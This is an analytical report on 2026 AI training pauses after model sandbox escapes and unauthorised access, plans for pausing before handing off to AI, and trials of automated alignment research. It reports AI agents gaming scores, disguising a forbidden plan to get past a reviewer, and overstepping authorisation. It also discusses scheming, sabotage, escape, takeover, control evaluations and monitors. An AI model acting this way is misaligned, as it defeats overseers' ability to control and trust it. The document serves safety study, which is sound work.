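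While training was stopped, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. On November 17 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

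Judged by release dates, the cancellation delayed OpenAI by two and a half to seven weeks. Afterwards, on September 28, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". If the company keeps to them, they could matter more than either pause, because the delays to each model would add up.

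### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though Axios explains that they hadn't technically escaped, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Although Anthropic had rejected a general pause, it halted some of its evaluations and training environments in 2026, so its disagreement with OpenAI was about how much to stop. Meta, which had reported sandbox escapes of its own, delayed a model.

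Anthropic's position had changed by the autumn. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). The company's partial pause in November, of at least six weeks, was longer than OpenAI's two training pauses combined (25 days). It was meant mainly to prevent a theft of model weights and did not follow one.

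Anthropic had little or no public lead to give up at the time. Its Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch's index in mid-November, and OpenAI released its new model that month without waiting. But a company can postpone one stage of training for six weeks more easily than it can stop development altogether.

### Restraint, or repairs after an accident

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considers the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She sees pacing more as developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards than as a fixed delay. OpenAI's actions fit that description fairly well. It stopped without waiting for a rival to agree, held its largest run until new requirements were in place, and cancelled a model that failed its tests. No team in *Intelligence Rising* showed such restraint with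 its final system, but those players were often deciding in the last turn, while OpenAI had good reason to expect to release more models.

A less flattering reading is that OpenAI paused training because it had to. Both pauses followed an escape and ended within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the software company Every, as saying that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread than they first thought. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, believes the effort was sincere but that more researchers would have left without a pause.

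OpenAI had other private reasons to act. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company whose products break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it might stop to repair those products even if it cared only about profit. Such repairs are weak evidence that a developer would stop if its only reason were an argument that its next model might be dangerous.

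Accidents alone don't explain why the companies responded differently. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, all but a few by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet OpenAI announced a pause in August, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards were enough, so managers evidently had some choice in how to respond. Anthropic's November delay is also some evidence against the idea that developers stop only after something has gone wrong, although the summer's incidents may have influenced that decision too.

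None of the pauses required a developer to hold back while a rival passed it, which is the real test in race models. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about half as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index, and OpenAI was in first place in September, after the August pause. Short pauses therefore seem to do little harm to a developer's competitive position, but the index doesn't show how far ahead OpenAI would have been if it had kept going, and no developer has yet stopped for as long as a rival might need to catch up.

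The public record is also incomplete. Outsiders hear about a pause if the company chooses to announce it, and they rarely hear about it when managers consider stopping but decide to carry on. A tally of announced pauses could therefore make developers look more careful than they are, or less careful if it misses small delays that they didn't think worth publicising.

The cases are also not independent, because they come from a handful of companies within a few months of 2026 and the same wave of incidents prompted most of them. The companies themselves supplied most of the facts about what they had stopped and why. Freedman expects the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both could change as models improve, so a developer that stopped for 11 days in September might not stop at all, or might stop for much longer,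 the next time a model escapes.

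## Plans for a cautious leader with a few months to spare

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and most of the effort went into repairing security. A developer that feared its next systems, and expected a careless rival to build similar ones within months, would need a plan for a longer stop, covering when to begin, what to work on and how to end. A few researchers have written such plans. Nobody has tried any of them, and their numbers are guesses by people who know the field well, but readers can check whether the steps follow and which assumptions matter most.

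### From one dilemma to five plans

Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote several essays in 2022 about what he called the AI deployment problem. A developer that deploys powerful AI too early may cause a catastrophe, but if it waits too long, a less careful developer may cause one instead. The essays follow an imaginary company, Magma, that is about to build AI capable of transforming the world. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Magma constantly tests whether its alignment attempts are working and uses AI systems to look for security holes through which a misaligned system could escape. He later wrote that a lead of several months could allow a great deal of automated alignment research, and that if this research failed, the same AI systems might at least produce convincing demonstrations of the danger.

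In Joshua Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* (January 2025), Magma first scales up its models aggressively, until they speed up its own research. It then chooses between automating its safety work, helping to bring about a coordinated pause, and giving up the race. The argument for scaling first is that a developer far behind the frontier has weaker AI assistants and less influence over everyone else. But scaling first also speeds up the race, and Magma may have no lead left when it wants to use one.

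In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asks who is willing to act and how much time that would provide. He describes five plans, one more than the title lists.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, cooperating internationally | About 10 years | Extensive safety research during a slow, controlled takeoff |
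| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort, using a lead that the government secures |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spending the lead on safety, then a quick handoff to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | No dedicated lead | Getting what safety research it can from a limited computing budget |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

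Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Part of that gap may arise because a world that managed to agree on Plan A would probably be more competent in other ways too. He still recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies can be decisive.

### The roadmap for Plan C

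In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan is mainly about a deal between the United States and China. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of its authors, also wrote an alignment roadmap that covers Plan C, the less fortunate case in which one company has to act largely alone. They call the roadmap a very rough draft.

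These plans assume that a responsible company is ahead and that its leadership will accept heavy costs, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of AI takeover. But the leadership still leans towards carrying on, and will take a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning. The plans also assume that rivals will overtake the company within 1 to 12 months. Greenblatt and Larsen call this period the lead, but for a company that intends to stop, the relevant number is the catch-up time, which may be longer.

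The roadmap has four phases.

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI systems triple the pace at which research staff can advance AI, or can do virtually all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Before that, Greenblatt and Larsen consider AI too weak to pose a major existential danger or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** comes next. The company keeps raising capabilities while it learns to contain its systems and to get good safety work out of them.
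3. **The pause** begins when AI is just capable enough to take over AI development and safety research. The company stops raising general capabilities and spends most of its remaining lead on making these systems trustworthy.
4. **The period after handoff** begins when humans let the AI systems build their own successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

The second phase is dangerous because the AI systems may be scheming, which means working against their developers while appearing loyal. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about a schemer secretly shaping the next generation of models, since whoever controls those models may eventually control everything else. Their second concern is sabotage of safety research, which could lead the company to trust a system it shouldn't. They rank escape lower because an escaped model would lose access to the company's data centres,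 and would need either another developer's computing power or a way to do great damage with very little of it.

To reduce these risks, the company would rely on testing. In control evaluations, it would check whether its safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them. This is the easiest kind of test to do, because the company has to estimate only the model's abilities, not its goals. To address scheming, the company would build models that resemble schemers in some way and try out remedies on them. Those remedies might not work on a real schemer, which would try to avoid being studied.

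The third kind tests whether a model does good work on questions that humans can't easily check. One suggestion is to give a model only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight. Another is to have it design a rocket without any trials and see if the rocket flies. A scheming model could do well on such tests until it had power, so the results are informative only if the company has already ruled out scheming.

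If the company catches a model scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen want it to tell the public, keep records that outsiders can trust and reconsider how it uses the model. They are unsure whether the company should train the model out of the behaviour, because this might mostly teach the model not to get caught. A company in a desperate hurry might accept that risk.

### Why the pause starts at the handoff threshold

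The threshold is the level of capability at which a model could run AI development and safety research if it were also aligned and had some narrow extra training. Stopping there is a compromise. More capable AI speeds up safety research and gives researchers something closer to the dangerous systems to study, but beyond the threshold, Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck. Researchers have to understand an AI system's work before they can check it, so a more capable system would spend more of its time waiting for them and would be harder to control.

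In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt suggests that AI systems no more capable than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. He thinks much smarter systems would be more likely to scheme and harder to align, so he would hand off to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed.

The threshold is hard to locate. Larsen's 80 percent interval for how much AI would speed up AI research at that point is 5 to 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain even about that. Coding ability may be a poor guide. If AI systems remain weak at the conceptual parts of safety research, they could speed up capability research enormously before they are fit to take over. A company might then reach very dangerous capabilities before it reaches the planned stopping point.

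Greenblatt and Larsen would stop earlier if the company can't control its systems all the way to the threshold, because continuing would risk an AI takeover before the pause begins. They would also stop earlier if the company's lead is unusually large, because it would then have time for one pause on the way and another at the threshold.

Poor security is a less obvious reason to slow down. Chinese developers may advance mainly by using leaked American models and methods, as the AI Futures Project partly assumes in its estimate of China's catch-up time. If so, the leader would lose little of its lead by slowing down. It might then advance only as fast as China could on its own, which would give everyone more time during takeoff, possibly without anyone ever stopping completely.

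The company might go past the threshold if it can still control smarter systems and is short of research ability, if it has a method that reliably prevents scheming at higher levels, or if it doesn't intend to hand off at all. One alternative to handing off is to upload human minds to computers so that people could work at the speed of AI. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, very tentatively, that this would take three to five years and a huge programme, even with powerful AI. They consider it almost hopeless for a company with less than a year.

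### What six months can buy

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and can use that time to pause development and work on safety. If it pauses when AI systems double the output of its safety researchers, it gets 12 months' worth of work. If it waits until they multiply that output by 10, it gets 60 months' worth. Waiting produces more work even if the lead shrinks in the meantime, unless the lead falls below about five weeks.

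AI will probably speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety results are harder to check. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt calculates the speed-up of safety research by raising the speed-up of AI research to the power 0.6. This gives the following figures for a six-month pause.

| Speed-up of AI research | Speed-up of safety research | Months' worth of safety work |
|---|---|---|
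| 3 (start of the second phase) | 1.9 | 12 |
| 5 (low end of Larsen's interval) | 2.6 | 16 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 30 |
| 46 | 10 | 60 |
| 100 (high end of Larsen's interval) | 15.8 | 95 |

A safety multiplier of 10 therefore requires AI that makes capability research about 46 times as fast. The last two rows may be too generous, since Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind after the speed-up passes 15. And 60 months' worth of labour isn't equivalent to five years of research, because experiments still need computing power and some have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The multiplier also helps only if AI systems can do useful alignment research at all, which has to be tested by experiment.

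Waiting also means building and running more dangerous systems. How much extra danger is worth accepting depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose that a handoff with no further safety work would end in catastrophe half the time, and that a fixed amount of safety work halves that risk. The table compares stopping early, which yields 12 months' worth of safety work, with stopping late, which yields 60. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of catastrophe on the way to the later stopping point is below the figure in the last column.

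| Work needed to halve the risk | Risk at handoff, early stop | Risk at handoff, late stop | Extra risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| 2 years | 35% | 9% | 29% |
| 10 years | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| 50 years | 49% | 47% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern helps show when waiting is worthwhile. If alignment is easy, the early pause is enough, and there is little reason to approach more dangerous systems first. If alignment is extremely hard, neither pause achieves much. The argument for waiting is strongest when the difficulty is in between, so that five years of work would solve a large part of the problem but one year wouldn't. Greenblatt and Larsen seem to have something like this in mind. They accept some risk of losing control before the threshold in exchange for more time to prepare the handoff.

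A leader could also use part of its lead early and save the rest. A first month spent on security and building tests might make the later months more productive, and an early pause would show whether the company can stop. The two tables leave this out because they count every month of safety work the same, whenever it happens.

### Why the leader can't spend its whole lead

If the leader pauses until its rival has almost caught up, the AI systems that take over will have no time to spare. Competition continues after the handoff, so those systems would face the same pressure to cut corners as the humans they replaced.

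Greenblatt doesn't expect the first trusted systems to be perfectly aligned, but he hopes they will be good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser, and that those successors will do the same for the next ones. He is fairly confident that some self-correcting process like this exists, though it may be hard to start. The process also takes time, because the AI systems have to work on alignment as well as capabilities while a rival works on capabilities alone.

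Suppose the next stage of capability takes a month when all the effort goes into capabilities. If keeping the new systems aligned takes an equal amount of effort, the stage takes two months, and the careful developer needs a one-month lead to finish at the same time as its rival. If alignment takes 10 times as much effort as capabilities, a possibility Greenblatt mentions, the stage takes 11 months and the developer needs a 10-month lead. He expects the extra effort to become small eventually, but it could be large at first.

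Greenblatt's overall guess is that AI systems with a good start would succeed more than 90 percent of the time with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though he puts a question mark after the 90 percent. Getting the good start, which the estimate assumes, is the difficult part. Most of the Redwood Research post sets scheming aside, although he says that avoiding it is a large part of the problem.

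If rivals would need six months to catch up, a developer that keeps one month in reserve can pause for five months. OpenAI's public lead in September 2026 was only seven weeks, and a developer with that lead and the same reserve could pause for less than three weeks.

The AI systems might also be able to lengthen the lead. They could give alignment methods to rivals, negotiate a slowdown, or help governments detect secret projects. Greenblatt and Larsen also list much more aggressive ways to stop rivals, including hacking and other sabotage. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that progress would first accelerate and then slow, perhaps within a couple of weeks, because the pace would frighten aligned systems and they might be better than humans at reaching agreements. But a rival that had not handed off to similar systems might still refuse to slow down.

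A company can give up more or less control at handoff. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, distinguishes trusting AI systems from letting them make the important decisions. He compares the second case to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict the kingdom's next war. In principle, a company could let AI systems decide nearly everything while guarding them so well that they couldn't seize power. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine, and guarding them would use up some of the time the handoff was meant to save.

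The same time pressure is why Greenblatt and Larsen don't simply keep humans in charge. Suppose the remaining work would take human researchers 25 years and a rival will be dangerous in three months. The company needs to do the work 100 times faster. If human checking limits it to 10 times faster, the work will take two and a half years. A company that spends too long checking may also find that its current systems can no longer finish in time. It then has to train stronger ones, which uses up more of the lead and requires more checking.

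### Whether a company would stop

The easiest objection to the roadmap is that no chief executive would follow it. A company at the handoff threshold would have the most valuable technology in the world and would be several months from losing its advantage. Greenblatt and Larsen largely agree, and expect companies to act much less reasonably, scaling past the threshold too fast and then handing off too late. Managers would want to keep humans involved, but the humans would gradually become too slow to follow events, and the AI systems would end up in charge without anyone having decided the systems were ready.

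They respond that a plan can be good advice even if people are unlikely to take it. Employees could also carry out parts of the plan at a less willing company. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, imagines a developer that pays lip service to safety and has about ten employees who are seriously worried. They get 3 percent of the company's computing power and can do what they like as long as they don't get in anyone's way. They could monitor the company's own use of its models, collect evidence of danger, and bring in safety methods developed by outsiders.

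Some readers thought even this was too hopeful. One commenter estimated that the team would get 0.3 percent of the computing power, and argued that almost every useful safety measure disrupts everyone else's work. Research that outsiders have already made cheap and easy to install therefore has the best chance of being used. A more willing company would also not have to spend part of its pause doing that research.

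The events of 2026 only partly support the sceptics. OpenAI did hold back its largest training run, although it was repairing known faults at the time.

A related objection is that too many things have to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* raises this objection to Google's safety plan of April 2025, which depends on at least eight conditions. If eight conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 43 percent. Plan C also has many conditions. It needs a responsible leader, a real lead, adequate security, working control methods, tests that transfer to models that actually scheme, and managers who stop when they said they would.

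The multiplication probably exaggerates the problem, because a company that is careful about one of these is more likely to be careful about the others. The roadmap also includes some alternatives, though nothing can replace the company's willingness to stop. If tests on artificial schemers prove useless, for example, the company could try to keep its models' reasoning readable, so that they can't plot without leaving traces.

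### Misjudging the lead

The leader may also be wrong about how much time it has. Public estimates of leads range from weeks to months, and they miss models that rivals have not released. Suppose the leader thinks rivals need six months to catch up, so it plans a five-month pause with one month in reserve. If they need only four months, a rival catches up while the leader is still a month from handing off. If they need eight, the leader hands off two months earlier than it had to and, at a multiplier of 10, gives up 20 months' worth of safety work.

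A sensible leader would not fix the length of the pause in advance. Greenblatt and Larsen would extend it if the systems look more likely to be scheming, and shorten it if rivals are closer than expected. The leader would therefore need preparations for handoff that are usable at short notice, even if more months would improve them. None of this protects against theft of the paused model, which would put a rival at the handoff threshold without any of the safety work.

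A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggests that developers find ways to prove how far ahead they are without revealing how they got there. Companies could then promise to yield to any rival that proved it had a sufficient lead. A developer that knew it was far behind would have less reason to take desperate risks, though, judging by Tan's model, a rival that learned it was close might take more risks.

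### Who counts as the careful one

Plan C begins with a responsible company in the lead, and most developers would probably say they are that company. If three companies each believe this, all three will scale aggressively to be ahead at the critical time. Whichever company wins will then have a smaller lead, and so less time for safety work. Tan's "saviour premium" expresses the same problem as a formula.

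Karnofsky has acknowledged that a company can always argue it must move quickly and raise money now to do good later, and he sees no failsafe way to decide which leadership deserves trust. In *We're not ready*, he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties don't refute his arguments, but they are a good reason to want tests of responsibility that don't depend on people close to the company.

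Outsiders could look for sacrifices a company has already made, such as cancelling releases or giving independent evaluators access. These signs are imperfect because a company may be careful only while it has little to lose by it. A promise to stop at a defined capability would be harder to fake if outsiders could see whether the company had reached it, but the handoff threshold is currently too vague for such a promise.

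Even a trustworthy company might not deserve the power it would win. Greenblatt and Larsen's list of possible endings includes one in which the leader persuades the government to bar all its competitors from building AI, and another in which the leader takes over the world. They list these as ways to prevent a misaligned superintelligence, not necessarily as outcomes they endorse. Control methods designed to stop an AI system from seizing power do little against executives who are authorised to switch those controls off. The AI systems need better strategic reasoning for the handoff, but that would also be useful to anyone planning a coup.

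One answer is to make the AI systems obey an institution instead of an individual. Greenblatt suggests a structure under ultimate human control, perhaps part of the US government, and he wants people to keep making the decisions about long-term values. The leader could also give away its alignment methods, which would leave many developers with aligned systems and no single winner. This works only if the methods take few enough resources for rivals to use them. Otherwise, the leader would again have to stay ahead of its competitors or stop them.

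*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international restraint can also concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that it may give up ground to authoritarian states. But several governments would at least have some say in a deal between states, whereas a company carrying out Plan C could make the most important decisions before most people knew there was a choice.

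### A plan that may well fail

Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They recommend it only because they think a leader with a few months to spare and reckless competitors has no better option. They also consider it plausible that a company will catch its models misbehaving, fail to convince the government, and keep using models that are probably scheming.

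Kokotajlo concludes that people should aim for a different situation. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, which the current race won't allow. The AI Futures Project therefore focuses mainly on a deal between governments. Greenblatt and Larsen also want the company to use the pause to make such a deal more likely, for instance by having AI systems design better ways to verify it. If that worked, Plan C would turn into Plan A or B partway through.

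Handing the company to a schemer after one month is worse than doing so after six, because in the other five months the rival might have stumbled or a government might have stepped in. The case for handing off early is therefore strongest when the leader is confident that its rival is close and that nobody else will stop that rival.

### Letting a rival overtake

A leader that doubts its own plan could pause capability work indefinitely, let its rivals pass and put all its resources into safety research, which it would offer to whoever is ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". The company would no longer have to finish its research before losing the lead, so it could keep working until the new leader hands off.

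Suppose this happens a year after the pause begins, and AI multiplies safety labour by 10 throughout. The company produces 120 months' worth of work, compared with 50 if it had paused for five months and then carried out the handoff itself. If all months of work are equally useful, giving up the race contributes more to safety as long as the new leader uses more than about 42 percent of the results. The new leader may use less than that, because its systems would be more capable than those the research was based on, and a company that is racing hard may ignore any method that slows it down. The company that stopped would also have to keep paying for its computing power with revenue from an ageing product.

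*Ten people on the inside* similarly says that responsible companies already behind an irresponsible leader should perhaps concentrate on research the leader can adopt and worry less about the risks of their own models. This advice is easier to follow because a company in second place has no lead to give up.

Stopping for good would also send a signal that is hard to fake, because the company would give up first place. An executive who warns of extinction while training a larger model is hard to believe. Stopping might persuade governments to act, or it might only remove the most cautious company from the industry. Greenblatt and Larsen note that a company that wants to keep racing would find it suspiciously convenient to claim that rivals would never use the research. The 2013 race model also allows for the choice to stop.

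They think it very unlikely that a company would do this, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. But they also find it plausible that it will seem obviously right in hindsight.

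## Trials of automated alignment research

A six-month lead allows 60 months' worth of safety work only if AI systems make safety research ten times as fast. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents, which can write code and run experiments over many steps without help, could do safety research. The agents did well on problems that came with a score and badly on those without one.

In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fixes safety failures in language models through extra training. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced results on the more ambitious problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents did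 better than human researchers. The team built the agents because it had far more ideas for alignment research than people to work on them.

### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models. Those models were small and open, with at most about 7 billion weights.

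| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
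| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and from training on the tests, and another copy of Claude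 Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce this.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean to penalise uneven progress. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 40 percent, compared with 57 percent under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

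The agents found ways to reduce each of the ten failures. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results didn't carry over to other tests. Agents like these are therefore not much use against a failure until someone has built several good tests for it.

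Chen and colleagues also ran an early test closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The comparison probably overstates how well Claude Sonnet 5 did, because it was optimising for that audit. The audit also covered only those ten failures.

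### One human attempt against 150

The trial compared the agents with 28 human researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, and the humans closed 20 percent. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

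Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could look at a score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, which biases it upwards. If random error typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will score about 5 points too high. That is far too little to explain the difference on deception. But humans might have done much better if they had been able to run a few experiments. Researchers at frontier companies, who have greater resources and incentives, might also have had better ideas.

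The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the new abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot". The revised wording describes the experiment better.

It is harder to dispute that the agents were cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each human researcher earned $150 an hour. Excluding the cost of chips, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned in eight hours.

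Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. They had all read the same literature survey, so they may already have known most of what a human adviser could tell them. They also tended to settle on one approach, with 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy using the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged to be novel, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy.

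A monitor that read the agents' reasoning afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

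### Two questions without a score

The same model did far worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper is about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which bears on alignment. The other is about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it expects. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

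The reviewers rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. Top conferences reject most human submissions too, but these two were far from being accepted.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

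The agents lacked judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like the human authors' own, but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer they could consult repeatedly rejected their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims without rethinking the research.

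Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. In one experiment, for example, training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared. More recent models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

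Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both trials, so most of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. The agents fixing sycophancy learned within an hour or two whether an idea had worked, and could try something else if it hadn't. The agent studying personas got criticism from its AI reviewer, but had to work out which complaints were fatal and how to respond.

### Agents that review each other

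A much larger experiment ran from August to November 2026, on subjects that included training methods and the inner workings of language models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 936 agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Humans chose the broad themes, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the studies and criticised each other's work. Twenty percent of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of similar human papers.

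*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with human papers. The agents averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the humans, but scored lower on novelty, at 7.05 to the humans' 7.45. AI judges may be biased towards the way AI systems write. When agents reviewed papers, they missed errors if they read only the text and caught more if they ran the code. Agents may therefore be able to check much of each other's work by rerunning it, but this doesn't establish that an experiment was worth doing.

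OpenAI's internal estimates, which cover AI research in general, suggest fast progress on shorter tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46 percent of such tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents still struggled with research judgement and with planning experiments, and some work that looked finished needed substantial correction.

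### Work that nobody can easily check

Much alignment research has no benchmark for scoring results. Chen and colleagues give the example of finding out what a model knows when it may be withholding information. Failures that first appear in a new model also have no benchmark. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need three months to test 150 methods, compared with two days at most in the trial with benchmarks.

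In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the main difficulty is judging the research that AI systems produce. Like Greenblatt, he would use AI systems that match the best human researchers to help align more capable ones. People could judge such a system's work directly, perhaps with help from other AI systems. They could also judge whether the system deserves trust by studying its behavior where they can check it and its inner workings as far as they can see them.

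Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or mathematical proofs can test. He would automate this research first and use it to improve methods for judging AI work, which would then make it safer to automate conceptual research, such as deciding whether a safety argument for a future system is sound. The results on the ten failures support the first part of this plan, but none of the 2026 trials tests whether success in that part makes conceptual work easier to judge.

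*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that conceptual work could go wrong even if the AI systems are honestly trying to do it well. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that looks convincing but contains a serious error that neither the humans nor the agents have noticed. The developer would then deploy a misaligned system believing it was safe, whereas a developer whose research produced no solution would at least know that it had failed.

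If a safety assessment depends on ten results, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a serious hidden error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40 percent. Reviewers who caught half of the errors would lower this to about 22 percent. Copies of the model that did the research might catch far fewer, because they would tend to share its blind spots.

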